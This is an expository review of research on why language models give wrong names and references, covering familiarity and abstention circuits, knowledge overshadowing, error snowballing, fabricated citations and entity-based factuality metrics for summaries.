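In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how familiarity and abstention interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for part of the model that was easier to interpret, built from 30 million *features*, which resemble latents. They could then graph how these features strengthened or weakened one another on a given prompt, and test the graph by altering the same features in the real model.

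One example uses an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. The model completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in the chat format, the model's output was an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. The features that activated this group respond to almost any exchange between a user and the assistant, which suggests that the model abstains by default. Features for unfamiliar names, which also appear to be active whenever a name comes up, further activated the group. For Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

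Altering the features mostly had the predicted effects. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features for the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact requested. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined to name a paper. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and none were active for Batson. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the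 model decline to name a paper by Karpathy too.

The Karpathy answer uses a real entity wrongly, as the Curie example does with Kraków. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that once the default refusal is off, the model produces something plausible. This mechanism is weak because the features respond to how familiar the name is, while the user has asked about one specific fact.

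This is the most detailed account of such an error in a commercial model, but it is based on a handful of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes. They call the cases existence proofs and a biased sample. A person needs a few hours to work out each case, even when the prompt is only a few dozen words long. Some tests also failed. For example, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline to answer about Michael Jordan. The researchers had to alter the features by large amounts compared with their normal activity, so the doubts about strong steering apply here too.

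### Early commitment and late correction

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at the last step before the first word of an answer. At that point the model gives every token a score, its *logit* $z$, which it then converts into a probability. They collected tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. The *commit-abstain margin* for an input $x$ is the highest score among answer tokens minus the highest score among abstention tokens:

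$$\Delta(x)=z_{\text{best answer token}}-z_{\text{best abstention token}} .$$

A margin of zero or more means that the model's most probable answer token is at least as probable as its most probable abstention token. In one example, Qwen3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, which made its top answer token about $e^{3.25}\approx 26$ times as probable as its top abstention token. The sign of the margin matched whether models went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

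They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Margins were generally lower on unanswerable questions and separated them from answerable ones with an AUROC between 0.640 and 0.913. Even so, the models favored answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

The margin is also a sum of contributions from the model's components, namely its attention heads and the blocks that process each token separately:

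$$\Delta(x)=\kappa(x)+\sum_k v_k(x),$$

where $v_k(x)$ is the push from component $k$ towards answering (positive) or abstaining (negative), and $\kappa(x)$ collects a few remaining terms. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached to each one a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and kept the model's own weights fixed.

The researchers first adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then ran the adjustment twice more from that starting point, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close them. Gates on unimportant components followed the pressure. The researchers labelled a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. Together these components form the Commit-Abstain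 Circuit, which made up 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

Commitment components tended to appear earlier than abstention components. Between 60% and 70% of the way through the layers, more than twice as many commitment components as abstention components had appeared, and the counts evened out only near the end. The running total of the margin rose until about 80% of the way through, whether or not the model eventually abstained. On questions where the model correctly abstained, the total then dropped sharply. On questions where it wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% and then fell too late for the model to abstain.

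Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold cut wrong decisions to answer by about a third but raised wrong abstentions from 32% to about 42%. Even with a thousandfold amplification, the model still answered some unanswerable questions. Strongly amplifying the commitment components nearly eliminated wrong abstentions.

Removing the abstention components made models answer more often, as expected, but so did removing the commitment components. In the second case, 31.7% of decisions switched from abstaining to answering and 3.4% switched the other way, and the margin became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. The labels reflect how a component's contribution differs between the two kinds of question, not only whether it pushes the model toward answering or abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the commitment components also carry much of the information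 about whether a question has an answer.

Adding up the contributions loses some of that information. A small classifier that received them separately was correct in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 points more than the margin, and cut wrong abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A classifier of the same size that used other, randomly chosen components averaged about 69%, no better than the margin.

One of the three benchmarks contains questions with no definite answer, another pairs questions with passages that do not contain the answer, and the third removes a document needed for a chain of reasoning. None of them is about unfamiliar names. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, so their account does not cover the Karpathy error. A question about an unknown person may well trigger the same late correction, but they did not test this.

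A model forced to begin its reply like a refusal may still go on to answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, shifted the activations of Qwen3-1.7B just before it began to answer questions it normally got wrong. Most replies then opened like a refusal, but only about a third became one, and the rest gave an answer. Supplying the opening words directly, without changing the activations, worked equally well.

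Without intervention, Qwen3-1.7B abstained on 147 of Kazei's 784 questions. All 147 were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all questions about such events mention a year. On the 296 questions about earlier events, the model never abstained and made 156 errors, such as confidently naming the wrong winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. A recent date in the question seems to trigger abstention in this model more than ignorance of the answer does.

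Kazei found no feature that marked made-up answers in Qwen3-1.7B, and suggests that the model attempts an answer by default and lacks the fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku has the opposite default, and later training may explain the difference. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had answered confidently and wrongly. Of the three small models that Kazei compared, Llama 3.2 3B's activations best predicted whether an answer would be correct.

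### Familiar names and unreliable facts

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and correctness on the same names. He tested four Polish models from the Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For athletes, cities, writers and musicians, he used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure names and 42 invented names per category. He asked the models "Who is...?" for people and "What is...?" for cities, and told them to answer in one sentence.

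Besides a probe, he used measures that need no training, because they only describe how activity is spread across the neurons of a layer. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, its share of the total is $p_i$, and the *inverse participation ratio* adds up the squared shares:

$$p_i=\frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},\qquad \mathrm{IPR}=\sum_i p_i^2 .$$

The ratio is 1/4 if four neurons share all the activity equally and 1/100 if a hundred do. Unfamiliar names tend to spread the activity more widely. At the last token of the question, the better of two such measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 across all models and entity types, compared with 0.99 to 1.00 for the probe.

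The untrained measures separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well as from invented ones, at 0.96 to 1.00, which suggests that invented names don't stand out only because they are odd strings of letters. The form of the names still plays some part, since the measures also partly separated obscure athletes from invented ones, at 0.70 to 0.82.

Familiarity was therefore close to perfectly readable in the smallest model, which got almost nothing right:

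| Bielik model | AUROC, famous against invented athletes | Famous athletes described correctly, strict grading | Famous athletes described correctly, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

An athlete counted as correctly described only if all five sampled answers passed. Small models often identified the person correctly but added an invented honour, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Strict grading also failed some answers only because they hit the length limit. Lenient grading did not penalise answers for hitting the limit, but it still penalised important invented achievements.

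For the famous athletes, no measure reliably predicted which descriptions would be wrong. Among the groups large enough to compare, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 without a consistent pattern. A familiarity check before the answer can therefore flag an invented athlete but not a real athlete's invented medal. Obeso and colleagues' probes, which read the activations while the model writes, address invented details like these more directly.

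The Bielik models hardly ever abstained. Their 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, included two abstentions and one hedged answer. The prompt's demand for a single sentence may have discouraged abstention but did not rule it out. Under the same prompt, Google's Gemma-4-12B abstained in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure ones, compared with 7 of the famous ones.

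The table covers four small models and one type of entity. Claude models did all the grading, so an error in their knowledge of Polish sport could affect every count. The familiarity test was easy because it compared famous names with invented ones. Its near-perfect scores do not show whether larger models are better at recognising moderately well-known names.

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka included entities of intermediate popularity, testing twelve models from four families on 1,200 real Polish entities in ten popularity bands and 240 invented ones. In the Polish-adapted families, Bielik and PLLuM, the probe's familiarity score generally rose with the number of page views. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3 it hardly rose, although the probe could still separate real from invented names. In Qwen3-14B it separated them with an AUROC of 0.86, but only 16%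 of the model's answers were correct even in the most popular band.

Of the four largest models, only Gemma-4-12B abstained. Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B each gave 1,600 answers without abstaining. Gemma-4-12B abstained in 52–64% of its answers about real people, depending on their occupation, but in only 3% of those about cities. How often it abstains therefore depends on the type of question as well as on familiarity.

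Steering worked in both directions on Gemma-4-12B. A push towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention on famous athletes from 24% to 100%. A push towards "familiar" lowered abstention on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Random pushes of the same size produced garbled text instead of abstentions. Because Brzezinka applied the pushes throughout the answer and estimated the direction from the same athletes he tested, the result shows only that familiarity can control abstention in this model, not that the model normally decides whether to abstain in the same way.

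### Larger and newer models

Some of the same differences are visible in the answers of large current models. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that when a panel of models was asked about people, one group often answered "unknown" and the other always wrote a confident biography. This fits the finding that models with similar familiarity signals can differ widely in how often they abstain. But outside researchers cannot read the activations of most leading commercial models, so they cannot tell whether a model that invented a biography had registered the name as unfamiliar.

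The internal evidence comes mostly from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues also found the circuit in models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, where their classifier raised accuracy by 6.3 points on questions from new datasets. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only commercial model examined, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

Reasoning is another gap in the evidence. Kazei and Brzezinka switched off written-out reasoning in the Qwen3 models, and both studies took their measurements just before the answer began. Current models often reason at length or search the web before answering. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many stored facts, so a name that seems unfamiliar at the end of the question may be familiar by the time the answer starts. Reasoning could equally make a model more likely to guess.

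Large models probably also represent familiarity, since every family examined does. We don't know how often they give a name anyway when an entity registers as unfamiliar. None of these studies estimates what share of the wrong names in everyday use comes from unfamiliar entities and what share comes from familiar entities about which the model lacks a particular fact.

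## How a wrong name is put together

A model writes a name token by token, so it can produce pieces that each fit the preceding text but together form a name or reference that does not exist.

### A reference that fits at every step

This illustration uses invented references. Suppose a model's training text on some narrow topic mentions four articles, ten times in all:

| Article | Mentions |
|---|---|
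| Moreau, 2004, *Isis* | 3 |
| Moreau, 1998, *Minerva* | 1 |
| Keller, 2004, *Centaurus* | 3 |
| Ito, 2004, *Centaurus* | 3 |

Suppose also that the model has not stored any article as a whole. It has learned only how common each surname is, which years go with each surname, and which journals go with each year. If it always takes the most probable piece, it starts with Moreau (4 of the 10 mentions), continues with 2004 (3 of Moreau's 4) and ends with *Centaurus* (6 of the 9 mentions from 2004). Each link occurs in the training text, but Moreau never published in *Centaurus*. The probability of the whole reference is

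$$0.40\times 0.75\times 0.67\approx 0.20 .$$

The model gives Moreau's real 2004 article a probability of only 0.10, because *Isis* is the less common journal for that year. If the model instead picks each piece at random according to its probability, 40% of the references it writes do not exist.

Real models can use all the earlier text, not just the last piece. But no model can memorise a separate continuation for every possible text. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* that models therefore often rely on a few fragments of the text and ignore the rest. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* describes models blending, paraphrasing or fabricating the details of a reference. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, many of the fabricated references on neurocritical care had plausible authors, recognisable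 journals and coherent page numbers.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models write 108,000 references on computer science topics and checked five fields in each. When Qwen2.5-32B had to list 15 references at a time, it got 40.2% of the titles and 40.6% of the years right, but only 13.1% of the author lists. It got 8.0% of the references fully right. If errors in the five fields were independent, it would have got only about 0.4% fully right. The model therefore probably recalls some references whole and assembles others from parts, although correct fields would also occur together if some topics were easier than others.

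A token's probability measures how well it fits the text so far, which may already contain a mistake. Researchers often use the average probability of an answer's tokens as the model's confidence. If each piece in the illustration is one token, the confidence is 0.61 for the non-existent reference and 0.49 for Moreau's real 2004 article. In *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025), six models answered questions about films, songs and basketball players, and their average confidence in their wrong answers was 0.765.

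Models can also give a wrong answer with high certainty when they have the right one stored. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) reported such errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. *HACK* (2025) found high certainty in 9% to 43% of the errors that models made despite having the right answer stored, depending on the model, prompt and measure. Correct answers had higher certainty on average, so probability is a useful clue, but many correct answers had low certainty.

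### Better-known names in the wrong place

A wrong piece can come from a similar but more common fact. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), pairs of training sentences share most of their words but differ in one detail that determines the ending. For example, "Happy New" continues with "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" with "Day". If the first is much more common, the model may write "Year" after both. Let $Y_a$ be the common ending, $x_a$ the detail that belongs with it, $x_b$ the rarer detail, and $X$ the shared words. The *relative hallucination rate* is

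$$R=\frac{p(Y_a\mid X,\,x_b)}{p(Y_a\mid X,\,x_a)} .$$

An $R$ of 0.5 means that the common ending appears half as often after the wrong detail as after the right one.

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial sentences of this type, with the common version between 2 and 100 times as frequent as the rare one. With $P$ as this ratio and $\alpha$ and $P_c$ as fitted constants, the results followed

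$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c} .$$

Going from a ratio of 2 to 20 therefore raises the rate by as much as going from 5 to 50. The rate also rose when the distinguishing detail was a smaller part of the sentence, and when the model was larger. For models fine-tuned on made-up facts, the rates predicted by the fitted curves were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate.

The training text contained no falsehoods, so bad data cannot explain these errors. The errors depend on how common one fact is compared with its competitor, so rarity alone cannot explain them either. The result on model size seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models correctly cite more obscure papers. Both findings may be true, since a larger model can store more facts and still confuse similar ones.

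The evidence from large models trained on ordinary text consists of individual cases. Asked who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. Asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian.

Either model may simply have lacked the right name. One way to find out is to weaken the competitor without teaching the model anything new. Zhang and colleagues compared the probability of each next token $y$ given the full prompt $X$ with its probability given a prompt $X'$ in which they had masked the neglected word, such as "African". They then ranked the tokens by

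$$\log p(y\mid X)-\log p(y\mid X') .$$

This lowers the rank of names that are just as probable without the word. On one set of questions, it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5% without retraining, so in many cases the right answer was already among the model's candidates but ranked below a wrong one.

Ni and colleagues looked for displacement in ordinary factual questions. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. When ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) was wrong, its answer was more popular than the correct one in about 40% to 70% of cases, depending on the subject. In 20% to 40% of cases, the wrong answer appeared with the question's entity in more Wikipedia articles than the correct answer did, as when the model names a film's producer instead of its director.

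These figures are less striking than they look, because an answer drawn at random from the correct answers to other questions would be more popular about half the time. The medians also differ by subject:

| Question | Median popularity of the correct answer | Median popularity of ChatGPT's wrong answer | Distinct names among the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 21 | 5 | 79% |
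| Performer of a song | 31.5 | 39 | 82% |
| Birthplace of a basketball player | 75 | 186 | 13% |

When asked for birthplaces, the model repeatedly named a few well-known cities, as displacement predicts. But the wrong directors it named were mostly different from one another, and were usually less well known than the right ones. Wikipedia counts are also only a stand-in for the training data, so the study can show that popularity and error are correlated, but not that one causes the other.

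### Fragments of the prompt

Sun and colleagues trace a wrong name to particular words in the prompt, which need not be next to each other. If $s$ is such a fragment and $o$ is the wrong output, the strength of their association is

$$\Psi(o,s)=\log\frac{P(o\text{ in the output}\mid s\text{ in the prompt})}{P(o\text{ in the output})} .$$

A value of zero means the fragment makes no difference, and a positive value means the wrong output is more common with the fragment present. In one example, a text describes a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". The right answer is Elvis Crespo, but the model gives Elton John, who was not born there. Adding the sentence "he never watched the Lion King" makes the model more likely to answer Elton John, despite the "never", because he wrote songs for that film.

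Sun and colleagues look for the fragment of a prompt that triggers an error by generating hundreds of variants, each with random tokens replaced by similar ones, and searching for the combination of tokens most strongly associated with the error. When they gave GPT-4o a link to a research paper and asked for a summary, it described a different, very famous paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization". Fragments of the link, including digits that stand for 2014, the year the Adam paper appeared, were enough to trigger this error. GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when gibberish or a sentence about a cat surrounded the link.

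In a larger test, the researchers kept half of each prompt's tokens and replaced the rest in four different ways. The same error returned in 46.5% of outputs from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 19.8% when the best standard method chose the tokens to keep. For Olmo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%. These averages include tasks with numerical answers, where Llama repeated its error 86.8% of the time. For biographies and references, the rate was about 30%.

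The researchers changed the prompts themselves, so this is causal evidence that fragments can trigger errors. The evidence for where the associations come from is correlational. The more often a fragment and the wrong output appeared in the same document in Olmo's public training data, the more reliably the fragment reproduced the error (a correlation of 0.72).

In this account, overshadowing occurs when a fragment is associated much more strongly with the wrong name than with the right one. If neither association is strong, the outcome depends mostly on chance. Repeated sampling could help distinguish the two cases. With overshadowing, the model should repeatedly give the same wrong name, and removing the fragment that triggers it should bring back the right one. If the model has no strong association, its answer should vary between samples, and editing the prompt should not produce the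 right name.

### Whether one error causes the next

Each name a model writes becomes part of the text it continues from. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with another false claim. When asked separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. This suggested that the models made some errors only to stay consistent with earlier ones, an effect the researchers called *snowballing*.

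Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often one unsupported claim follows another in long answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model made an unsupported claim 29% of the time after a supported one, which implies about 50% after an unsupported one.

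The model's uncertainty about the next token rose at the first error but fell by half within one token. Semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning, was about 30% lower for later errors in a run than for the first. A wrong name can therefore make the false details that follow it look more certain.

On one benchmark Chakrabarti reports, the estimated error rate of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose by 153% over the course of an answer, from 11% to about 28%. The smallest model's rose by only 14%, from 63% to about 72%. The larger model got worse faster but was still far more accurate at the end, so these figures support a narrower claim than his conclusion that larger models are less reliable.

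In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an early error causes later ones. They took biographies by GPT-4o, changed a fact in the first sentence, such as the actor Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue from there. The share of correct facts fell slightly in the second sentence, from 92.0% to 91.5%, and rose slightly across all the text after the first sentence, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

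In unaltered biographies, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in consecutive facts, and almost none between errors further apart. They call this weak, but it may not conflict with Chakrabarti's measurements. If about 9% of facts are wrong, a correlation of 0.1 means that an error is more than twice as likely after a wrong fact as after a correct one (roughly 18% versus 8%).

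The disagreement is therefore mostly about causes. Several errors can occur in a row because the model knows little about one period of a person's life, even if no error causes another. Chakrabarti compared claims only within answers that contained both correct and incorrect ones, which only partly solves this problem.

He also ran an intervention in which a stronger model scored each possible next token. Where the two models' scores differed greatly, he made the tokens with unusually large differences less probable, while keeping the average difference the same. This cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74% in six models. However, tokens that the stronger model scores as very improbable are more likely to be false. The intervention could therefore work by importing the stronger model's knowledge, even if earlier errors don't cause later ones.

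Planting an error is a cleaner test of snowballing, where one error leads to more, but a birthday off by a year has few consequences for the rest of a biography. A wrong profession or nationality would affect many later names. Researchers could plant errors of that kind in text for models of several sizes to continue, and also correct natural errors before the model continues. These tests would show whether snowballing happens and whether it increases with model size.

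### Asking for more than the model knows

Zhao and colleagues offer another explanation for errors late in an answer. They suggest that the model runs out of facts it knows well. When they asked GPT-4o for biographies, 94.5% of the facts were correct at 100 words and 90.5% at 500 words. In a short biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, the model wrote that he served as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. In a longer version, it added a sentence that wrongly dated his promotion to 2009.

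Accuracy depended on how much the model had to write about one subject, not on the length of the preceding text. A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92% accurate whether it followed 100 or 400 words on their early life. When the model wrote one 400-word answer on early life and another on career, 86.0% of the facts were correct. When each 400-word answer instead gave 200 words to each subject, 88.3% were correct. The difference is small, and the experiment covers only one model, but snowballing would not easily explain it because the answers were equally long.

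The effect is larger when models are asked for references. In Chen, Quan and colleagues' data, an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters got 55.2% of titles right when asked for five references and 34.4% when asked for fifteen. Across all models, the error rate jumped at the third reference in a list and then levelled off. This looks more like models running out of the papers they can cite most reliably than like errors accumulating.

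A model runs out of papers it knows sooner on some subjects than on others. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote literature reviews on mental health, and its rate of invented references varied sharply with how familiar the topic was. A question that presupposes something non-existent is a more extreme case, because the model has no correct detail to give.

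### Internal features for different errors

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a few active features, have also turned up features that accompany particular kinds of wrong answer. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, studied Gemma 2 9B on 1,800 question-and-answer samples, half of them wrong. For each feature $i$, they calculated how far it pushed the model towards the wrong token and away from the correct one:

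$$C_i=a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^\top(\mathbf{u}_{\text{wrong}}-\mathbf{u}_{\text{correct}}) .$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's strength, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction, and each $\mathbf{u}$ is the vector the model uses to turn its activations into a score for the corresponding token.

Among the 50 features with the highest scores, two were most active when the model replaced one entity with another, such as Edison with Tesla or Rowling with Tolkien. Two others accompanied wrong numbers. One appeared when the model gave the year 1993 regardless of the question, and the other when it shifted a number, for example by four years. A probe using 100 such features detected errors with an AUROC of 0.93 on similar questions and 0.80 on a different set.

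The evidence is correlational, although the researchers call their method causal. The formula estimates a feature's direct contribution to the scores, and the probe shows that the features predict errors, but the researchers never turned a feature off to see whether the model would then produce the right name. They also picked the four features partly because their strongest examples were nearly all errors, so the close match between feature and error type may not be typical.

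Chen, Quan and colleagues intervened on individual neurons in Qwen2.5-32B. They first trained a probe for each field of a reference to detect errors in that field. Each probe worked well on its own field, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92, but was close to guessing on the others, at 0.46 to 0.59. The fields overlapped more in a Mistral model. They then selected between 30 and 224 neurons per field whose activity was associated with errors, and changed the strength of that activity while the model wrote.

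Multiplying the activity of the title neurons by four cut title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7%, but it also cut author accuracy to zero and lowered accuracy in every other field. The researchers did not amplify random neurons for comparison, so the result may show only that large changes disrupt the model.

Switching off the selected neurons raised title accuracy to 82.8%, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. Author accuracy rose from 17.5% to 23.7% when the author neurons were off, but switching off the year and venue neurons lowered accuracy in those fields. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a gain of six percentage points is about six references. Across the five fields, the advantage over random neurons narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p=0.062$).

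## Counting entities against a source text or a registry

The simplest way to measure entity errors is to extract the names from a model's text, look each one up in a fixed reference, and count the ones that are missing. For a summary, the reference is usually the source document, and for software packages it is a public registry. Programs can do every step, so researchers can check hundreds of thousands of answers.

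### Precision and error rate

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, proposed a measure called *precision-source*. A name-recognition program finds the $N(h)$ named entities in a summary $h$. If $N(h\cap s)$ of them have a match in the source $s$, then

$$\text{prec}_s=\frac{N(h\cap s)}{N(h)} .$$

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, count the misses instead. Their models continued a short prompt freely, so there was no source to summarise, and they used the Wikipedia article on the topic as the reference. Their *named-entity error rate* is

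$$\mathrm{NE_{ER}}=\frac{|\mathrm{HALLU_{NE}}|}{|\mathrm{ALL_{NE}}|},$$

where $\mathrm{ALL_{NE}}$ is the set of named entities in the model's text and $\mathrm{HALLU_{NE}}$ is the set of those that the article does not contain. Given the same names, reference and matching rule, the error rate is one minus the precision.

Here is an invented news item, followed by a summary of it:

> The European Medicines Agency opened a training centre in Lyon on Monday. Its director, Maria Keller, thanked the physicist Paul Moreau for his advice. Moreau will now return to Toronto.

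> The EMA, based in Amsterdam, has opened a training centre in Toronto. Its director, Paul Keller, thanked Moreau.

Both groups accept a name if any part of it appears in the source, apart from words such as "the".

| Name in the summary | Match in the source | What a careful reader would find |
|---|---|---|
| EMA | no | correct, an abbreviation of the agency's name |
| Amsterdam | no | true, but absent from the source |
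| Toronto | yes | wrong, the centre is in Lyon |
| Paul Keller | yes, through "Keller" | wrong, the director is Maria Keller |
| Moreau | yes | correct |

Three of the five names match, so the precision is 60% and the error rate is 40%. But the count accepts both wrong names and flags two true ones, so Moreau is the only name it classifies correctly for factuality. The total still equals the number of factually correct names, which is also three, because the errors cancel out. If the measure is faithfulness, flagging Amsterdam is correct, and the precision should be 40%.

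### Where the count goes wrong

Extraction errors can change the score of an unchanged text. If the program misses "Amsterdam", precision rises to 3 in 4, or 75%. If it splits "Paul Keller" into two names, both parts match, because the source also mentions Paul Moreau, and precision becomes 4 in 6, or 67%. Nan and colleagues found no extraction or matching errors when they checked ten news summaries by hand, but that is a small sample. General-purpose programs can also fail on gene names, chemical formulas and legal citations. Nan and colleagues left out dates, times and numbers because these take too many forms to match reliably, so a wrong year doesn't affect their score.

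The matching rule is lenient so that "Barack Obama" can match an article that contains only "Obama", but this also lets corrupted names through. "Zac Goldwin", the summariser's version of Zac Goldsmith, would pass because of "Zac", and "Gabriel Lippard" would pass because of "Gabriel". Requiring the full name to match would catch these errors but would also reject the correct "Barack Obama".

Neither rule matches different names for the same thing. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, give a medical example in which "myocardial infarction", "MI" and "heart attack" count as three entities. On their entity index, where higher is better, a good summary that used such synonyms scored 0.272, below the 0.298 for a summary with invented conditions. When they mapped each name to its concept in UMLS, a large medical vocabulary, the good summary scored higher, at 0.470 against 0.345. Over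 50 medical articles, however, the mapping raised the index by only 0.007 on average, so synonyms may have a large effect on only a few texts.

True background knowledge is a larger problem in news summaries. A count based only on matching would treat every name from outside the article as an error, but about half of those names in Cao and colleagues' data were true. Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2025) observe in *Not all Hallucinations are Good to Throw Away* that legal experts also rely heavily on outside knowledge to put a document's main entities in context when they summarise it.

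Even human-written summaries can score badly. Nan and colleagues found that their precision was 96.6% in one news collection but only 79.3% in another, XSUM. XSUM uses an article's first sentence as the summary and the rest as the source, so a real name lowers the score if the rest of the article doesn't repeat it. A model trained on such pairs can learn to add names that are not in the source. When Nan and colleagues removed the pairs with unmatched names from the training data, the summariser's precision rose from 93.6% to 98.2% on test articles filtered in the same way.

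The Toronto error is harder to catch because the name is in the source and only its relation to the training centre is false. Cao and colleagues define an entity as hallucinated if a reader cannot infer it from the source "in its generated context". This covers the Toronto error, but someone has to read both texts to apply it. Nan and colleagues left relations to future work. Across news, medical, legal and financial texts, Katwe and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.2 between their entity scores and their relation scores, so a good entity score is weak evidence that the names are in the right places. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) criticises Nan and colleagues' measure for reducing everything to one number, which doesn't separate types of entity or show how serious an error is.

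Despite these faults, the error rate can be a useful rough measure. Lee and colleagues compared it with human judgements of how factual 200 continuations were. Because more errors mean less factual text, the correlations were negative: −0.77 with the judgements of one author, who checked each text carefully, and −0.46 with the majority vote of that author and two crowd workers. The error rate fell from 63.7% for a model with 126 million parameters to 33.3% for one with 530 billion. But text can also have a low error rate because it contains little information. When the largest model always chose the most probable token, the rate fell to 20.9%, and the text became far more repetitive.

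### An entity score as a training reward

An automatic score can also serve as a training target. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index*, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2025) trained a summariser to maximise the Entity Hallucination Index (EHI). A higher EHI is meant to indicate fewer errors, despite the name. The same researchers published its full formulas in *CHI*.

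The index compares the names in the source ($I$), a human-written reference summary ($R$) and the generated summary ($G$). Let $n_G$ be the number of names in the generated summary, $n_{RG}$ the number it shares with the reference, $n_{IRG}$ the number in all three texts, and so on.

| Factor | Intended meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| EF (extractiveness), rewarded | names from the source that belong in the summary | $3n_{IRG}/(n_I+n_R+n_G)$ |
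| PH (positive hallucination), rewarded | useful names also found in the reference | $2n_{RG}/(n_R+n_G)$ |
| NH (negative hallucination), penalised | names in neither the source nor the reference | their share of $n_G$ |
| OF (over-focus), penalised | names copied unnecessarily from the source | $2n_{IG}/(n_I+n_G)$ |
| LF (lost focus), penalised | important names left out | $(n_R-n_{IR}+n_{IRG})/(n_R+n_G)$ |

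The index is then

$$\mathrm{EHI}=\frac{e^{\mathrm{PH}}+e^{\mathrm{EF}}}{e^{\mathrm{PH}}+e^{\mathrm{EF}}+e^{\mathrm{NH}}+e^{\mathrm{OF}}+e^{\mathrm{LF}}} .$$

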